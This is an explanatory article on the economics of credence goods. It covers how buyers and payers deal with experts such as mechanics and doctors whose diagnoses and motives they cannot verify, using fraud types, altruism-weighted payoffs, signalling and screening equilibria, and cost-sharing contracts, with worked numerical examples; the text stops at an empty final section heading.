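# Credence goods and agent altruism: how buyers screen experts whose motives they cannot verify

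## What credence goods are and why the expert's motives matter

A credence good is a good or service whose seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, and whose suitability the buyer often cannot judge even after use. The usual examples are car repairs, surgery, dental work, legal advice and taxi rides through an unfamiliar city. Economists call the seller an expert. She diagnoses the need and usually also supplies the treatment, a term that covers a new gearbox as well as an operation.

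The term "credence good" comes from Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. They added it to a classification by the economist Phillip Nelson, who had sorted goods by when a buyer finds out what he is getting. With a search good he finds out by inspecting it before he pays, and with an experience good only by using it. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, a 2011 laboratory study by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter, gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. With a credence good the buyer may never find out. Suppose a car has stopped, the mechanic replaces the engine, and the car runs again. The owner knows that a new engine was enough, but not whether some oil would have done as well, because the car would run just the same.

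Bad outcomes can be as uninformative as good ones. Emons (1997), in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, points out that brake shoes changed too early work exactly like brake shoes changed on time. He also notes that a wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was sound at the last check-up, so a toothache does not prove that the dentist did anything wrong.

Darby and Karni identified two features of these markets. One is the buyer's ignorance, and the other, according to *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020), is the saving from having one person do both diagnosis and treatment. Repairing a transmission while it is open costs less than closing it and having a second mechanic open it again. Where the saving is small, as with drugs, one person can prescribe and another can sell, which removes much of the temptation to cheat. Where it is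 large, the person who recommends the treatment also earns money from providing it. The mechanic knows more than the customer about what the customer ought to buy, whereas in the better-known problem George Akerlof analysed in 1970, a used-car dealer knows more about the car and conceals a defect.

### Three kinds of fraud

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, use a leaking car cooler to distinguish three kinds of fraud. Some leaks can be fixed with a new gasket, while others require a new cooler. A mechanic who changes the gasket when the cooler is broken undertreats, and the leak returns after a few days. A mechanic who installs a new cooler when a gasket would have been enough overtreats. A mechanic who fits a gasket but bills for a cooler overcharges.

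Undertreatment and overtreatment waste resources. In the short run, overcharging only moves money from buyer to expert, but fear of it can do damage later by leading people to put off repairs, pay for extra opinions or avoid experts altogether. Buyers can notice undertreatment because the car breaks down again, but an overtreated car runs perfectly, which is why courts and warranties can't do much about overtreatment. Whether a buyer notices overcharging depends on whether he can see what the mechanic did. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) opens with folk advice on this point, which is to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk.

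In a Swiss field experiment by Felix Gottschalk and colleagues, summarised by Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, a patient who needed no dental work visited 180 dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment. Emons cites an older finding from the Swiss canton of Ticino, where ordinary patients had 33% more of the seven most important operations than doctors and their families. This suggests that surgeons operate less on people who can check their advice. Fear of lawsuits may also explain part of the gap, because lawyers' families had operations about as rarely as doctors' families, and lawyers do not know much medicine.

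The two main protections in the theory are verifiability and liability. Verifiability means that the buyer can check which treatment the expert supplied, though not whether it was needed. A mechanic can provide it by leaving the old part in the buyer's trunk. This rules out overcharging, which is billing for a treatment that was not supplied. Liability rules out undertreatment, because a warranty, statute or professional code bars the expert from leaving the buyer with an insufficient treatment. Neither protection deals directly with overtreatment, but overtreatment only tempts an expert who cannot overcharge, since a mechanic who can bill for an engine without fitting one has no reason to pay for the engine.

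### When prices keep a selfish expert honest

Dulleck and Kerschbamer showed that a selfish expert does not always cheat when she can, and their result is the benchmark for the rest of the subject. In their model, each buyer has either a minor or a serious problem and knows only the probability α that it is serious. An expensive treatment cures both problems, and a cheap one cures only the minor problem. The expert, who cares only about profit, posts a price for each treatment. The buyer then decides whether to come in, and if he does, the expert diagnoses, treats and bills him.

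In this example, the cheap treatment costs the expert 20 and the expensive one costs 70. A cure is worth 130 to the buyer, α is 0.4, and we ignore the cost of diagnosis.

With verifiability but no liability, only equal mark-ups remove the expert's gain from lying. If she posts prices of 35 and 85, she earns 15 on either treatment and gains nothing by recommending the wrong one. If she posts 35 and 100, she earns 15 on the cheap treatment and 30 on the expensive one, so she will tell every customer they need the expensive one. If she posts 35 and 75, she earns 15 and 5, so she will give the cheap treatment even to customers with serious problems.

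Even a selfish expert earns most by setting equal mark-ups, because buyers can work out from her prices what she will do and pay accordingly. An expert with no competitors can charge a buyer, on average, whatever the visit is worth to him. If equal mark-ups make her honest, the visit yields a cure worth 130 at an average treatment cost of 40, and she keeps 90. If her prices commit her to selling everyone the expensive treatment, she keeps 130 less 70, or 60. If they commit her to selling everyone the cheap one, it works for only 60% of buyers, so buyers will pay 78 on average, and she keeps 78 less 20, or 58. Competition between experts shifts the surplus to buyers by pushing the mark-ups down to zero and the prices to 20 and 70, but the mark-ups stay equal.

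Under liability without verifiability, equal mark-ups are useless. An expert with prices of 35 and 85 would do the cheap repair on every minor problem and charge 85 for it. Buyers expect this, so only the higher price counts for them, and the expert may as well post one price for any cure. With a single price she gains nothing by exaggerating the diagnosis, and she loses 50 if she fits an expensive part that the car does not need. Competition drives the single price to the average cost of treatment,

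20 + α × (70 − 20) = 40.

The expert then makes 20 on each minor problem and loses 30 on each serious one, so she breaks even on average. In the model, she must treat everyone she diagnoses, including the buyers on whom she loses money. If both protections hold, it is enough that the expensive treatment does not carry the larger mark-up. If neither holds, the expert always does the cheap repair and charges for the expensive one.

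Dulleck and Kerschbamer see signs of both price patterns in real markets. Many garages use standard job times and charge one hourly rate, which roughly resembles an equal mark-up, and American health maintenance organisations charge members a fixed fee whatever care they need. These examples are only suggestive, but Dulleck and Kerschbamer later tested liability and verifiability in a laboratory experiment with Sutter.

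The result requires other conditions besides one protection and the right prices. Buyers must be alike, or an expert with market power will sell an honest diagnosis to some and a blanket overtreatment to others. A buyer must also be committed to the expert once she has diagnosed him. If second opinions are cheap, a rival can offer the minor repair alone for less than 40, attract everyone with a minor problem, and leave the single-price expert with the expensive cases. Buyers must also know what treatments cost the expert to work out the mark-ups, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call a very strong assumption.

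The result fails if the market is different enough. Chiu and Karni model two repair shops that charge the same hourly rate, have queues of varying length, and serve customers who differ in how much they mind searching and waiting. They find no equilibrium without fraud. Emons models experts with a fixed number of working hours and does find honest equilibria, but an expert with too few customers will fill her time with unnecessary repairs unless repairs earn her nothing. Honest prices are therefore possible, but they shouldn't be assumed in any given market.

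Even the theory of the selfish expert relies on a small amount of goodwill. With prices of 35 and 85, the expert earns 15 whatever she does, so she has no reason to lie or to tell the truth. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that an indifferent expert treats correctly and that everybody knows it. Without this assumption, the model has other equilibria, in which buyers suspect experts with equal mark-ups of mistreating them on purpose. Dulleck and Kerschbamer regard those equilibria as implausible, and note that slight guilt about giving the wrong treatment would have the same effect as the assumption.

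### Putting a number on concern for the buyer

In *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, an article on which much of health economics builds, Arrow (1963) observed that people expect a physician, unlike a salesman, to act out of concern for the customer's welfare. They also expect her advice about further treatment to have nothing to do with her income. Arrow explained this by the lack of insurance against treatment that does not work. With such insurance, a patient would in effect pay by results and would not care how much more the doctor knew. Without it, and unable to supervise her, he relies on a social obligation, which Arrow described as part of what the doctor sells, though the buyer cannot thoroughly inspect it.

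Economists after Arrow turned this concern into a number. Write the expert's payoff as

own income + β × the buyer's benefit,

where her income is the price less the cost of treatment, and the buyer's benefit is the value of the cure to him less the price he pays. The altruism weight β says how much she values one unit of his benefit relative to one unit of her own income. At zero she is the selfish expert of the benchmark. At one she counts his gains exactly like her own. A negative β makes her spiteful, willing to give up some money to see him worse off.

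An expert with these preferences cheats only if her gain exceeds β times the buyer's loss. She therefore stays honest if β is at least the ratio of her gain to the buyer's loss. With the treatment costs above, this ratio varies a good deal from one fraud to another.

| Fraud | Posted prices | Expert gains | Buyer loses | β needed to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtreating a minor problem | 35 and 100 | 15 | 65 | 0.23 |
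| Undertreating a serious problem | 35 and 75 | 10 | 90 | 0.11 |
| Overcharging for a minor problem | 35 and 85 | 50 | 50 | 1 |

A modest concern for the buyer will keep an expert from committing the wasteful frauds, because they hurt him far more than they enrich her. She will still overcharge if she values her own money even slightly more than his, because she gains exactly what he loses. An expert who cannot bring herself to lie would not overcharge, but her motive is honesty rather than altruism, and Balafoutas and Kerschbamer distinguish the two in their review.

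The effect of an expert's altruism also depends on how the buyer's benefit is defined. In some models, a conscientious expert cares about fixing the buyer's problem but not about what the buyer pays. A surgeon, for example, might be devoted to her patients' health but indifferent to their finances. By this measure, overtreatment doesn't harm the buyer, because the problem still gets fixed, so no value of β, the weight the expert gives to the buyer's benefit, will prevent it.

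### A second unknown

In the benchmark model, the only thing the buyer does not know is his own diagnosis. Because he knows what the expert wants, he can predict her conduct from the prices without understanding anything about engines.

That prediction fails once β varies among experts and only the expert knows her own β. At prices of 35 and 100, a mechanic with β = 0 sells everyone the expensive repair, while one with β = 0.3 gives each car the repair it needs. Both charge the same prices, and the result often looks the same to the owner because the car runs either way. Since he can't tell which repair the car needed, he can't tell the mechanic's motive either, and he may have learned little about it even after ten contented years at the same garage. Patients have the same problem with surgeons, as do people who follow an AI system's recommendations without being able to inspect what its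 developer built it to pursue.

Let λ be the share of conscientious experts, those whose β is high enough to prevent overtreatment, and suppose the rest are selfish. At a garage that charges 35 for a small repair and 100 for a large one, a buyer's average benefit is 69 if the mechanic is conscientious and 30 if she is selfish. Another garage charges 50 and 100. Its mark-up is 30 on both repairs, so even a selfish mechanic has no incentive to overtreat, and the buyer's average benefit is 60. He does better at the cheaper garage only if λ is above about 0.77. If λ is lower, he does better at the more expensive one, and a conscientious mechanic at the cheaper garage loses a customer she would have treated well. In this literature, trust is the willingness to buy or to follow a recommendation without independent proof. Distrust includes refusing to do so or, as in this example, paying extra for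 a safeguard.

The calculation treats λ as the same at both garages, although the mechanics chose their own prices and their motives may have influenced those prices. Economists study whether a buyer can learn about those motives from the prices. They call the expert's private characteristic, here her β, her type.

In signalling, the informed side moves first and the other side draws conclusions. Arrow's doctor signals when she avoids looking as if she were out for money; "The very word, 'profit,' is a signal that denies the trust relations," he wrote. But in his account a doctor must act, or at least appear to act, as though income did not come first, and a selfish doctor can keep up that appearance too if it doesn't require giving up too much. In screening, the uninformed side moves first. A buyer, or a payer such as an insurer or public body that contracts with the expert on his behalf,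 offers several options designed so that different types of expert will pick different ones. A health service might let doctors choose between a flat salary and a fee for each procedure, in the hope that the choice reveals their motives. The outcome is called separating when types act differently and so reveal themselves, and pooling when they act alike.

Sorting people by type usually costs money. Suppose a selfish doctor will take a post for at least 100, while a conscientious one will take it for 90 because she gets some satisfaction from her patients' recovery. Each figure reflects a participation constraint, the requirement that the expert prefer the contract to walking away. A payer who cannot tell the two apart and wants to hire both has to offer 100. The conscientious doctor then receives 10 more than she needed. This is her information rent, the extra payoff she keeps because her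 type is private. She has no reason to reveal that she would have worked for less.

Learning an expert's motive may therefore be difficult and expensive, but it may also be unnecessary. With equal mark-ups, a buyer needs only an expert who does not wish him ill. With liability and a single price, even a mildly spiteful mechanic would not give up 50 to fit a part that does the owner no harm. Most real prices are not set in these ways, and most buyers could not tell if they were. Can a buyer find out how much an expert cares about him, and when does he need to?

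## Models in which experts set prices and buyers infer their motives

A buyer usually sees an expert's prices before he learns anything else about her, and what he can infer from them depends on what a selfish expert would charge. Fong (2005), in *When Do Experts Cheat and Whom Do They Target?*, studied a market in which every expert is selfish and every buyer knows it. He found that an expert without competitors may never lie about a diagnosis, because buyers sometimes refuse the expensive repair. Liu (2006), in *Credence Goods Markets with Conscientious and Selfish Experts*, restates this result and then adds conscientious experts.

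As before, the cheap repair costs the expert 20 and the expensive one 70. An unrepaired minor problem now costs the buyer 40, and an unrepaired serious one costs him 100. His problem is serious with probability α = 0.3. Liability holds but verifiability does not. The expert can send a buyer away after diagnosing him, which she cannot do in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's benchmark.

That freedom costs her money. If she could bind herself to treat everybody, she would charge a single price of 58, the buyer's average loss, and keep 23 after average costs of 35. But 58 does not cover the cost of a serious repair, so she would rather send a buyer away once she has diagnosed a serious problem. Buyers know this, so they would conclude that anyone she offers to treat at 58 has a minor problem, which is worth only 40 to fix, and they would refuse.

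So she posts a price of 40 for a minor repair and 100 for a serious one, each equal to what the repair is worth to the buyer. On a minor problem, she earns 20 if she tells the truth and 80 if she calls it serious and the buyer believes her. But in equilibrium only a quarter of buyers accept the price of 100, so lying earns her 20 on average, the same as telling the truth. She can't lie even occasionally, because 100 is the most that a serious repair is worth, and a buyer who saw any chance that his problem was minor would refuse to pay it.

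Each buyer is indifferent between accepting and refusing at 100, so the one-in-four rate more plausibly describes a group of buyers, some warier than others, than any one buyer's decision.

The refusals keep the expert honest but leave serious problems unrepaired. Three in ten buyers have a serious problem, and three quarters of those refuse the repair. Each refusal wastes 30, the difference between the buyer's loss and the cost of preventing it, so the average social loss is 6.75 per visit. The expert bears all of it, since she earns 16.25 instead of 23.

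Fong mainly studied how this honesty breaks down. When customers differ in ways the expert can see, the expert cheats selectively instead of charging them different prices, and the targets include customers who value the repair highly. Customers may then tell the expert less about themselves and get worse service as a result.

### Liu's two types of expert

Liu keeps the monopoly but makes the expert conscientious with probability λ and selfish otherwise. The conscientious expert's payoff is

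price − cost of the repair + β × the loss she prevents.

She puts no weight on what the buyer pays. Liu assumes that β is at least the cost of a serious repair divided by the loss it prevents, here 70/100 or 0.7, so she would do the serious repair for free if she had to. She also values money, so she charges as much as she can.

Liu suggests two interpretations of the conscientious expert. The expert may get satisfaction from the work itself, or may be a new garage that solves problems cheaply to build a reputation for competence and expects to profit later. If the second interpretation is right, an expert whom a buyer identifies as "conscientious" is motivated by future profit. Liu's model covers only a single visit.

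In the game, chance first determines the expert's type and the severity of the buyer's problem. The expert, who knows her type, posts one or two prices. She then diagnoses the buyer and either declines to treat him or quotes a price from her list. Finally, he accepts or walks away. He has to infer both her type and the severity of his problem from only the list and the quote.

Liu finds two kinds of equilibrium. In a uniform-price equilibrium, both types of expert post the same single price, so the buyer cannot infer the expert's type from it. For example, when λ is 0.5 and the price is 50.6, the conscientious expert repairs every problem. The selfish expert repairs only minor problems, earning 30.6 on each, because she would lose 19.4 on each serious one.

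A buyer who hears an offer at this price can work out that his problem is probably minor, because half of the experts would have sent him away with a serious one. The chance that it is serious falls from 30% to about 18%, and his expected loss falls from 58 to 50.6. That is the most he will pay. In general, the highest price the two types can share is

(αλ × 100 + (1 − α) × 40) / (αλ + 1 − α).

It rises from 40 when λ is near zero to 58 when λ is one. When more experts are conscientious, a larger share of treatment offers goes to people with serious problems, so an offer is worth more.

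Liu calls the selfish expert's conduct overcharging because a buyer with a minor problem pays 50.6 for a cure worth 40. This differs from overcharging in the sense of billing for a repair that the expert did not make. The conscientious expert also charges 50.6 for a minor repair, and differs from the selfish expert only in how she treats serious problems. A buyer whom the expert declines to treat learns that his problem is serious and that she is selfish, but in a monopoly he cannot go to another expert.

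In a nonuniform-price equilibrium, buyers can infer the expert's type from her price list. The selfish expert posts 40 and 100, as in Fong's model, and a quarter of her buyers accept the higher price. The conscientious expert posts a single price of 43.2 and repairs everything, and every buyer accepts. Buyers would pay her up to 58 if they were sure she was conscientious. But at 58 a selfish expert would copy her, treat only the minor problems and earn an average of 26.6 per visit. At 43.2 the selfish expert would earn 16.25 by copying, the same as from her own list, so she has no reason to switch. The conscientious expert therefore charges 14.8 less than buyers would be willing to pay, to distinguish herself from the selfish type.

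She does not want to copy the selfish expert either. The two-price list would earn her more money, but three quarters of the buyers she quoted 100 would leave with their problems unsolved, and she cares too much about the repairs to accept that.

Liu also finds revealing equilibria in which the selfish expert charges less than 100 for a serious repair. These are worse because the high price makes her honest. At a price of 85, for instance, she claims that about one in seven minor problems is serious, and buyers accept that price 31% of the time. More serious problems get repaired than at 100, but some buyers with minor problems now refuse as well, and the average social loss from a visit to a selfish expert rises from 6.75 to 7.6.

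### Unexpected prices and the choice of equilibrium

Both kinds of equilibrium depend on how a buyer interprets a price that no expert charges in equilibrium. Liu assumes that the buyer takes an unexpectedly low price as a sign of a conscientious expert and an unexpectedly high one as a sign of a selfish expert. Suppose both types charge 50.6 in equilibrium. If an expert quotes 55 instead, the buyer infers that she is selfish and that his problem is minor, because a selfish expert would not do a serious repair for 55. If she quotes 75, he infers that she would quote it for any problem, so the repair is worth 58 to him on average. He refuses in both cases, so no expert gains by raising her price.

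Liu defends these beliefs by arguing that a conscientious expert has more to lose from a refusal, because she forgoes the satisfaction of the repair as well as the fee. She is therefore less likely to risk a higher price. The argument is reasonable, but the beliefs can also support odd outcomes. If λ is 0.01, the shared price is barely above 40 and a selfish expert earns about 14. She would earn 16.25 from Fong's list if a quarter of buyers accepted the price of 100, as they do in his market. She keeps to the shared price only because buyers are suspicious of any higher one.

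The Cho-Kreps intuitive criterion, a standard test in game theory, rules out some of these beliefs. Under it, a buyer should not attribute an unexpected price to a type of expert who could not gain from that price even if the buyer accepted it. This eliminates revealing equilibria in which the conscientious expert charges less than she needs to in order to be recognised. If she charged 42, for example, she could raise her price to 43 and buyers should still recognise her, because a selfish expert would earn less at 43 than from his own price list. The test does not rule out the shared-price equilibria, since both types would prefer a higher price if buyers accepted it.

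Many equilibria remain, and Liu selects the most profitable one. The conscientious expert repairs every problem in all of them, so she ranks them by profit just as the selfish expert does, and a monopolist is likely to have the stronger bargaining position. Under this rule the comparison is simple. Both types prefer the shared price once it can exceed 43.2, the price at which a conscientious expert can set herself apart. That happens when λ passes

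1 / [8 − α/(1 − α)] = 0.132,

where 8 is (100 − 40)(100 − 20) divided by (100 − 70)(40 − 20). The formula printed in Liu's 2006 text ends in "− α" instead, which would put the switch at 0.130. That appears to be a slip, because the profits given in the appendix to the same paper are equal at 0.132.

### When more conscientious experts make things worse

The table shows how the example changes as λ rises. The buyer's gain is how much better off he is, on average, than he would be if no expert existed.

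| λ | Prices | Social loss | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 and 100 | 6.75 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 43.2 (conscientious); 40 and 100 (selfish) | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.15 | 43.6 (both) | 7.7 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 45.8 (both) | 6.75 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 50.6 (both) | 4.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

As the share of conscientious experts, λ, rises from zero, the social loss first falls from 6.75 to about 5.9. At λ = 0.132 it jumps to 7.8, because the selfish expert switches from her two-price list to the single price and sends away every buyer with a serious problem. Before the switch, a quarter of those buyers got the problem repaired. The loss then falls again, but until λ reaches 0.25 it stays higher than it would be with no conscientious experts.

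The last column shows that conscientious experts benefit buyers financially only when buyers can recognise them. When the types charge the same price, the expert captures the full value of a visit. This is true even if every expert is conscientious, because each one repairs every problem but charges 58 to prevent an average loss of 58. If she also put some weight on the buyer's money, buyers would gain little unless she valued it as highly as her own.

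Liu's result depends heavily on the rule for choosing between equilibria. The revealing equilibrium exists at every λ between zero and one. If the market stayed in it, the loss would be 6.75 × (1 − λ), and a larger share of conscientious experts would always reduce that loss. The harm appears only if experts move to the shared price as soon as they gain from doing so. A monopolist plausibly would, but the model does not require her to.

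### How much depends on the other assumptions

The example also requires the buyer's average loss to be below the cost of a serious repair. If at least half of all problems were serious, the average loss would be at least 70, and a single price could cover even the expensive repair. Liu shows that both types of expert would then charge the average loss and treat everyone, with no waste. Selfish experts therefore cause waste in this model when serious problems are rare but expensive. In *Equilibrium Information in Credence Goods*, Liu and Ma (2022) find that every equilibrium is inefficient in a more general model where the loss can take any value in a range. The efficient result may therefore depend partly on the assumption that the loss has only two possible values.

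The assumption about β is stronger than the example requires. At a price of 43.2, the conscientious expert loses 26.8 on a serious repair, so she will do it if β is at least 0.27. She will prefer her single price to the selfish expert's list if β is at least 0.36. An expert with only mild concern for the buyer, such as a β of 0.1, would send the buyer away as a selfish expert does, because she would lose 12 on a serious repair even at the highest possible shared price of 58 and would value the cure at only 10. In this model, λ should therefore count only experts who are willing to lose money on a buyer.

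The revealing equilibrium depends more on monopoly than the other equilibria do. Buyers gain 14.8 on average from visiting an expert they know to be conscientious, and nothing from visiting a selfish one. With only one expert, they can't choose between the two types, but with many, they would all go to the conscientious ones. Selfish experts would then have no customers, which would give them a reason to copy the single price. Liu concludes that the revealing equilibrium cannot hold under competition.

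In Liu's competitive market, selfish and conscientious experts can sometimes charge the same price in equilibrium. Experts post prices before buyers choose whom to visit, and search costs are so high that a buyer never tries a second expert. Competition pushes the shared price down to the average cost of treatment, which is 35 in the example. Conscientious experts break even at that price, while selfish ones turn away serious cases and earn an average of 10.5 per visit. A selfish expert who charged less to attract more customers would reveal that she is selfish. Buyers would then expect a cheaper minor repair from her but no serious repair. They prefer to visit an expert of unknown type at 35 if λ, the share of conscientious experts, is above 0.54, so the equilibrium holds only if most experts are conscientious.

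This result also depends on the high search cost. Suppose that λ is 0.6 and that buyers whom selfish experts turned away could keep searching until someone treated them. Conscientious experts would then treat every serious problem, and their average cost would rise from 35 to about 41, so they could no longer break even at a price of 35.

The 2006 paper claims only that selfish experts in a competitive market can still conceal their motives by charging the single price and turn away serious problems. It does not calculate the loss in a competitive market without conscientious experts, so it cannot show that adding them makes such a market more wasteful. The published version, *Credence Goods Markets With Conscientious And Selfish Experts* (2011), reports that conscientious experts may lead selfish ones to commit more fraud, both in a monopoly and under competition. Liu also makes the testable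 prediction that the gap between an expert's prices for different problems should shrink as competition grows, because only the single price can survive competition.

### Experts who care less when they are poor

Liu treats β as a fixed trait, but in *Inefficiency and Regulation in Credence Goods Markets with Altruistic Experts* (Farukh, Kerkhof and Loebbing, 2020), it depends on how well the expert is doing. All experts in this model have the same preferences, which buyers know, so there are no hidden types. The buyer cannot see the quality of the service or make his payment depend on it.

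The expert's payoff in their model is

W(income) + the sum of her buyers' benefits,

where each buyer's benefit is the value of the service to him less the price he pays. The function W rises with income, but by less and less. One more unit of money matters a great deal to an expert who earns little and less to one who earns a lot, while a benefit to a buyer always counts the same. In terms of the altruism weight, β equals 1/W′, where W′ is the value she places on one more unit of income. It therefore rises as she gets richer, although Farukh and colleagues assume that it always stays below one. She improves her service until the cost of a little more quality equals β times what that quality is worth to the buyer.

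The expert's income here means her earnings minus what she could earn in her next-best job. When it is zero, by assumption she provides only the minimum quality.

If an expert has only one customer, he can get better service by paying her more, because being better off makes her care more about him. He may well choose to pay more than the minimum for this reason. This doesn't work with many customers, because each customer's payment has too little effect on her income. Suppose that an expert has 100 customers, and that careful work costs her 10 more per customer than quick work but is worth 30 more to each of them. She will be careful if β, the weight she gives to a customer's benefit relative to her own income, is at least one third. Suppose also that β reaches that level when her income is 500. If every customer paid 15 above the cost of quick work, she could do careful work for all of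 them and still have an income of 500, and each customer would be 15 better off. But a customer who paid the extra 15 alone would raise her income to only 15 and would still get quick work, so no customer pays it.

Each customer's payment improves the service that all the others receive, but he ignores this externality when he decides what to offer. In the model of Farukh and colleagues, each buyer is too small to affect the expert's income noticeably, so every buyer offers the lowest price the expert will accept and receives the lowest quality. Competition does not make experts less honest in the benchmark, but it does here, because an expert who earns no mark-up is too poor to care about her customers.

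A regulator can fix this by setting a price or a minimum price above the market level. The best price for buyers is the one they would choose collectively, and both they and the experts do better at that price than in the free market. Raising the price further benefits experts but hurts buyers. Farukh and colleagues count these higher prices as efficient too, in the restricted sense that no other fixed price would be better for everyone. Their argument therefore supports some regulation of fees but does not show that the fees a profession actually charges are reasonable. Quality also remains too low at any regulated price, because an expert whose β is below one gives less than full weight to the buyer's benefit from quality.

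A subsidy would not work, because if the government paid experts a supplement for each customer, they would accept lower offers, buyers would cut their offers by the same amount, and experts would be no richer. A regulated price can also fail if new experts can enter the market freely. Higher fees attract entrants until the same customers are split among so many experts that the extra profit has almost gone, and most of the extra care may go with it. Farukh and colleagues show that when the market is large, a regulated price combined with a cap on the number of experts is better for both buyers and experts than the price alone. They offer this as a reason why so many professions have both fee schedules and licensing. Wolfgang Pesendorfer and Asher Wolinsky had earlier made a different case for minimum prices, which relied on second opinions. In their model, price competition leads experts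 to put less effort into diagnosis, and a price floor stops this.

The theory depends on people caring more about others when they have more money. Farukh and colleagues cite experiments with the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money with a stranger. In these experiments, people who have more to divide give more away. Farukh and colleagues also analyse a German household survey. To separate the effect of income from the possibility that generous people choose badly paid jobs, they use changes in average pay within each person's occupation. They estimate that an extra 100 euros of net income raises the probability of donating to charity by 2.4 percentage points and the amount donated by 13 euros.

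These findings support the general assumption better than its application to experts. A surgeon who gives more to charity after a pay rise may not take more care over her patients. The survey estimate also depends on the assumption that a rise in an occupation's pay affects donations only through income, but higher pay might also make people feel more secure in their jobs. The most relevant evidence cited is a study by Alexander Rasch and Christian Waibel, who found more overcharging at German garages in critical financial condition. But a selfish owner has less reason to protect the reputation of a garage close to bankruptcy, so the pattern does not show that being poorer made owners care less about their customers.

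In the main version of this model buyers make the offers, but Farukh and colleagues also consider experts who post prices. The outcome with low prices and minimum quality is still an equilibrium, but there are others. In some of them, buyers go only to experts who charge a particular price. They avoid anyone who charges less because they believe she has no other customers, so she must be poor and will do careless work. Farukh and colleagues exclude such equilibria because they doubt that buyers could coordinate in this way. These buyers reason in the opposite way to those in Liu's model, who take an unexpectedly low price as a sign of a conscientious expert. A buyer cannot tell from prices alone which interpretation is right, because that depends on whether experts differ mainly in character or in income.

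## Contracts that separate altruistic providers from others

A buyer reading an expert's price list can infer the expert's motives only from the prices, but an insurer or health service can write the terms itself. It can choose terms that lead a doctor who is indifferent to patients' welfare to treat them well, or offer several contracts and infer doctors' motives from the ones they choose. Most research on such contracts concerns medicine, where someone other than the patient pays and the patient mostly accepts what the doctor orders.

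### When the payer knows how much the doctor cares

Ellis and McGuire (1986), in *Provider Behavior Under Prospective Reimbursement*, worked out the best contract for a doctor whose concern for patients is known. In 1983 Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, had stopped reimbursing hospitals for their costs and begun paying them a fixed amount for each admission, based on the diagnosis rather than the amount of care the patient got.

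In their model, a doctor decides how much hospital care to give a fully insured patient. More care helps him up to a point, after which the risk of infection and the time lost outweigh any benefit. The doctor's payoff is

the hospital's profit + β × the patient's benefit.

The patient pays nothing, so no price is subtracted from his benefit. The money in the formula belongs to the hospital, so β measures something slightly different from a mechanic's private altruism. Ellis and McGuire expect β to lie between zero and one, largely because hospitals have power over their doctors. A low β may therefore reflect a doctor's weak position in the hospital as much as her character.

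The payer gives the hospital a fixed sum per patient and reimburses part of the cost of treatment. Let s be the cost share, the fraction of treatment cost that the hospital bears itself. The doctor keeps adding care until

β × marginal benefit = s × marginal cost.

Care is efficient when its marginal benefit equals its marginal cost, so the payer gets the right amount by setting s, the share of the cost the hospital bears, equal to β, the weight the doctor gives to the patient's benefit. For example, a doctor who gives the patient's benefit half its proper weight will choose the efficient amount if her hospital bears half the cost.

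Suppose the marginal benefit of care is 100 − 10q, where q is the number of units the patient has received, and each unit costs 20. The efficient quantity is then 8. A doctor with weight β supplies 10 − 2s/β units.

| Cost share | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.8 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full reimbursement) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 8 | 8.75 | 9 |
| 1 (fixed payment only) | 2 | 6 | 7.5 | 8 |

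Under full reimbursement, any doctor who cares about her patient at all continues until more care would do him no good. Under a fixed payment, only a doctor with β = 1, whom Ellis and McGuire call a perfect agent, gives the efficient amount, and everyone else gives too little. Ellis and McGuire therefore recommended a mixture of the two. The mixture also has a smaller fixed payment, so a hospital gains less by admitting people who barely need care or by moving patients into a better-paid diagnosis. The hospital loses less on an expensive patient too, so it has less reason to turn him away.

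The payment system may also change which doctors a hospital wants. Ellis and McGuire argue that hospitals compete for doctors who believe in extensive treatment when reimbursement more than covers costs. Under fixed payments, hospitals prefer doctors with a low β and may drop the others. The average β in a hospital could then fall without any doctor becoming less caring.

To set s equal to β, a payer has to measure β. Ellis and McGuire propose comparing how patients and doctors respond to cost. In the example, a well-informed patient who had to pay for his own care would use 0.1 units less for each one-unit rise in its price. A doctor with β = 0.5 cuts care by 0.2 units when her hospital's cost rises by the same amount. A doctor who cared less about her patients would cut care by more. Dividing the patient's response by the doctor's gives β, which here is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5.

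The method requires that patients' demand reflect the true value of care to them. In 1986 there was little evidence to apply it to. Members of one Seattle health maintenance organisation, which received a fixed fee per member, had about 40% fewer hospital admissions and 25% lower spending than fully insured fee-for-service patients. Ellis and McGuire concluded from this kind of evidence that doctors are imperfect agents. But they warned that such an organisation has to attract members from more generous plans, which affects how much it cuts care. Researchers have since estimated similar weights from the treatment records of dialysis patients.

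### One cost share for doctors who differ

A cost share of 0.5 leads to efficient care only when the doctor has β = 0.5. At that share, a doctor with β = 0.25 supplies 6 units, which is too few, and one with β = 0.8 supplies 8.75, which is too many. Efficient care produces a surplus of 320 per patient. The undersupply reduces that surplus by 20, and the oversupply reduces it by only 2.8.

If half of all doctors have β = 0.25 and half have β = 0.8, the best single cost share is about 0.3. This is much closer to the share that would be best for the less caring doctor alone, because she changes her treatment more when the share is wrong. The payer sets the share mainly to stop her from undertreating and accepts that the more caring doctor will give a little too much treatment, 9.25 units. The average loss is 4.3 per patient.

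In an example this simple, the payer could avoid even that loss. Since every unit costs 20, the payer could reimburse the first 160 of costs in full and nothing after that. Any doctor with β between zero and one would then stop at 8 units, and the payer would not need to know her β. In practice, though, the payer cannot tell from a bill for 160 that the patient received 8 units. A wasteful hospital might have spent the same money on 6, and full reimbursement of the first 160 gives it no reason to be less wasteful. Hidden altruism is a serious problem when the payer can see what the hospital spent but not what care the patient received.

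### Letting doctors choose their cost share

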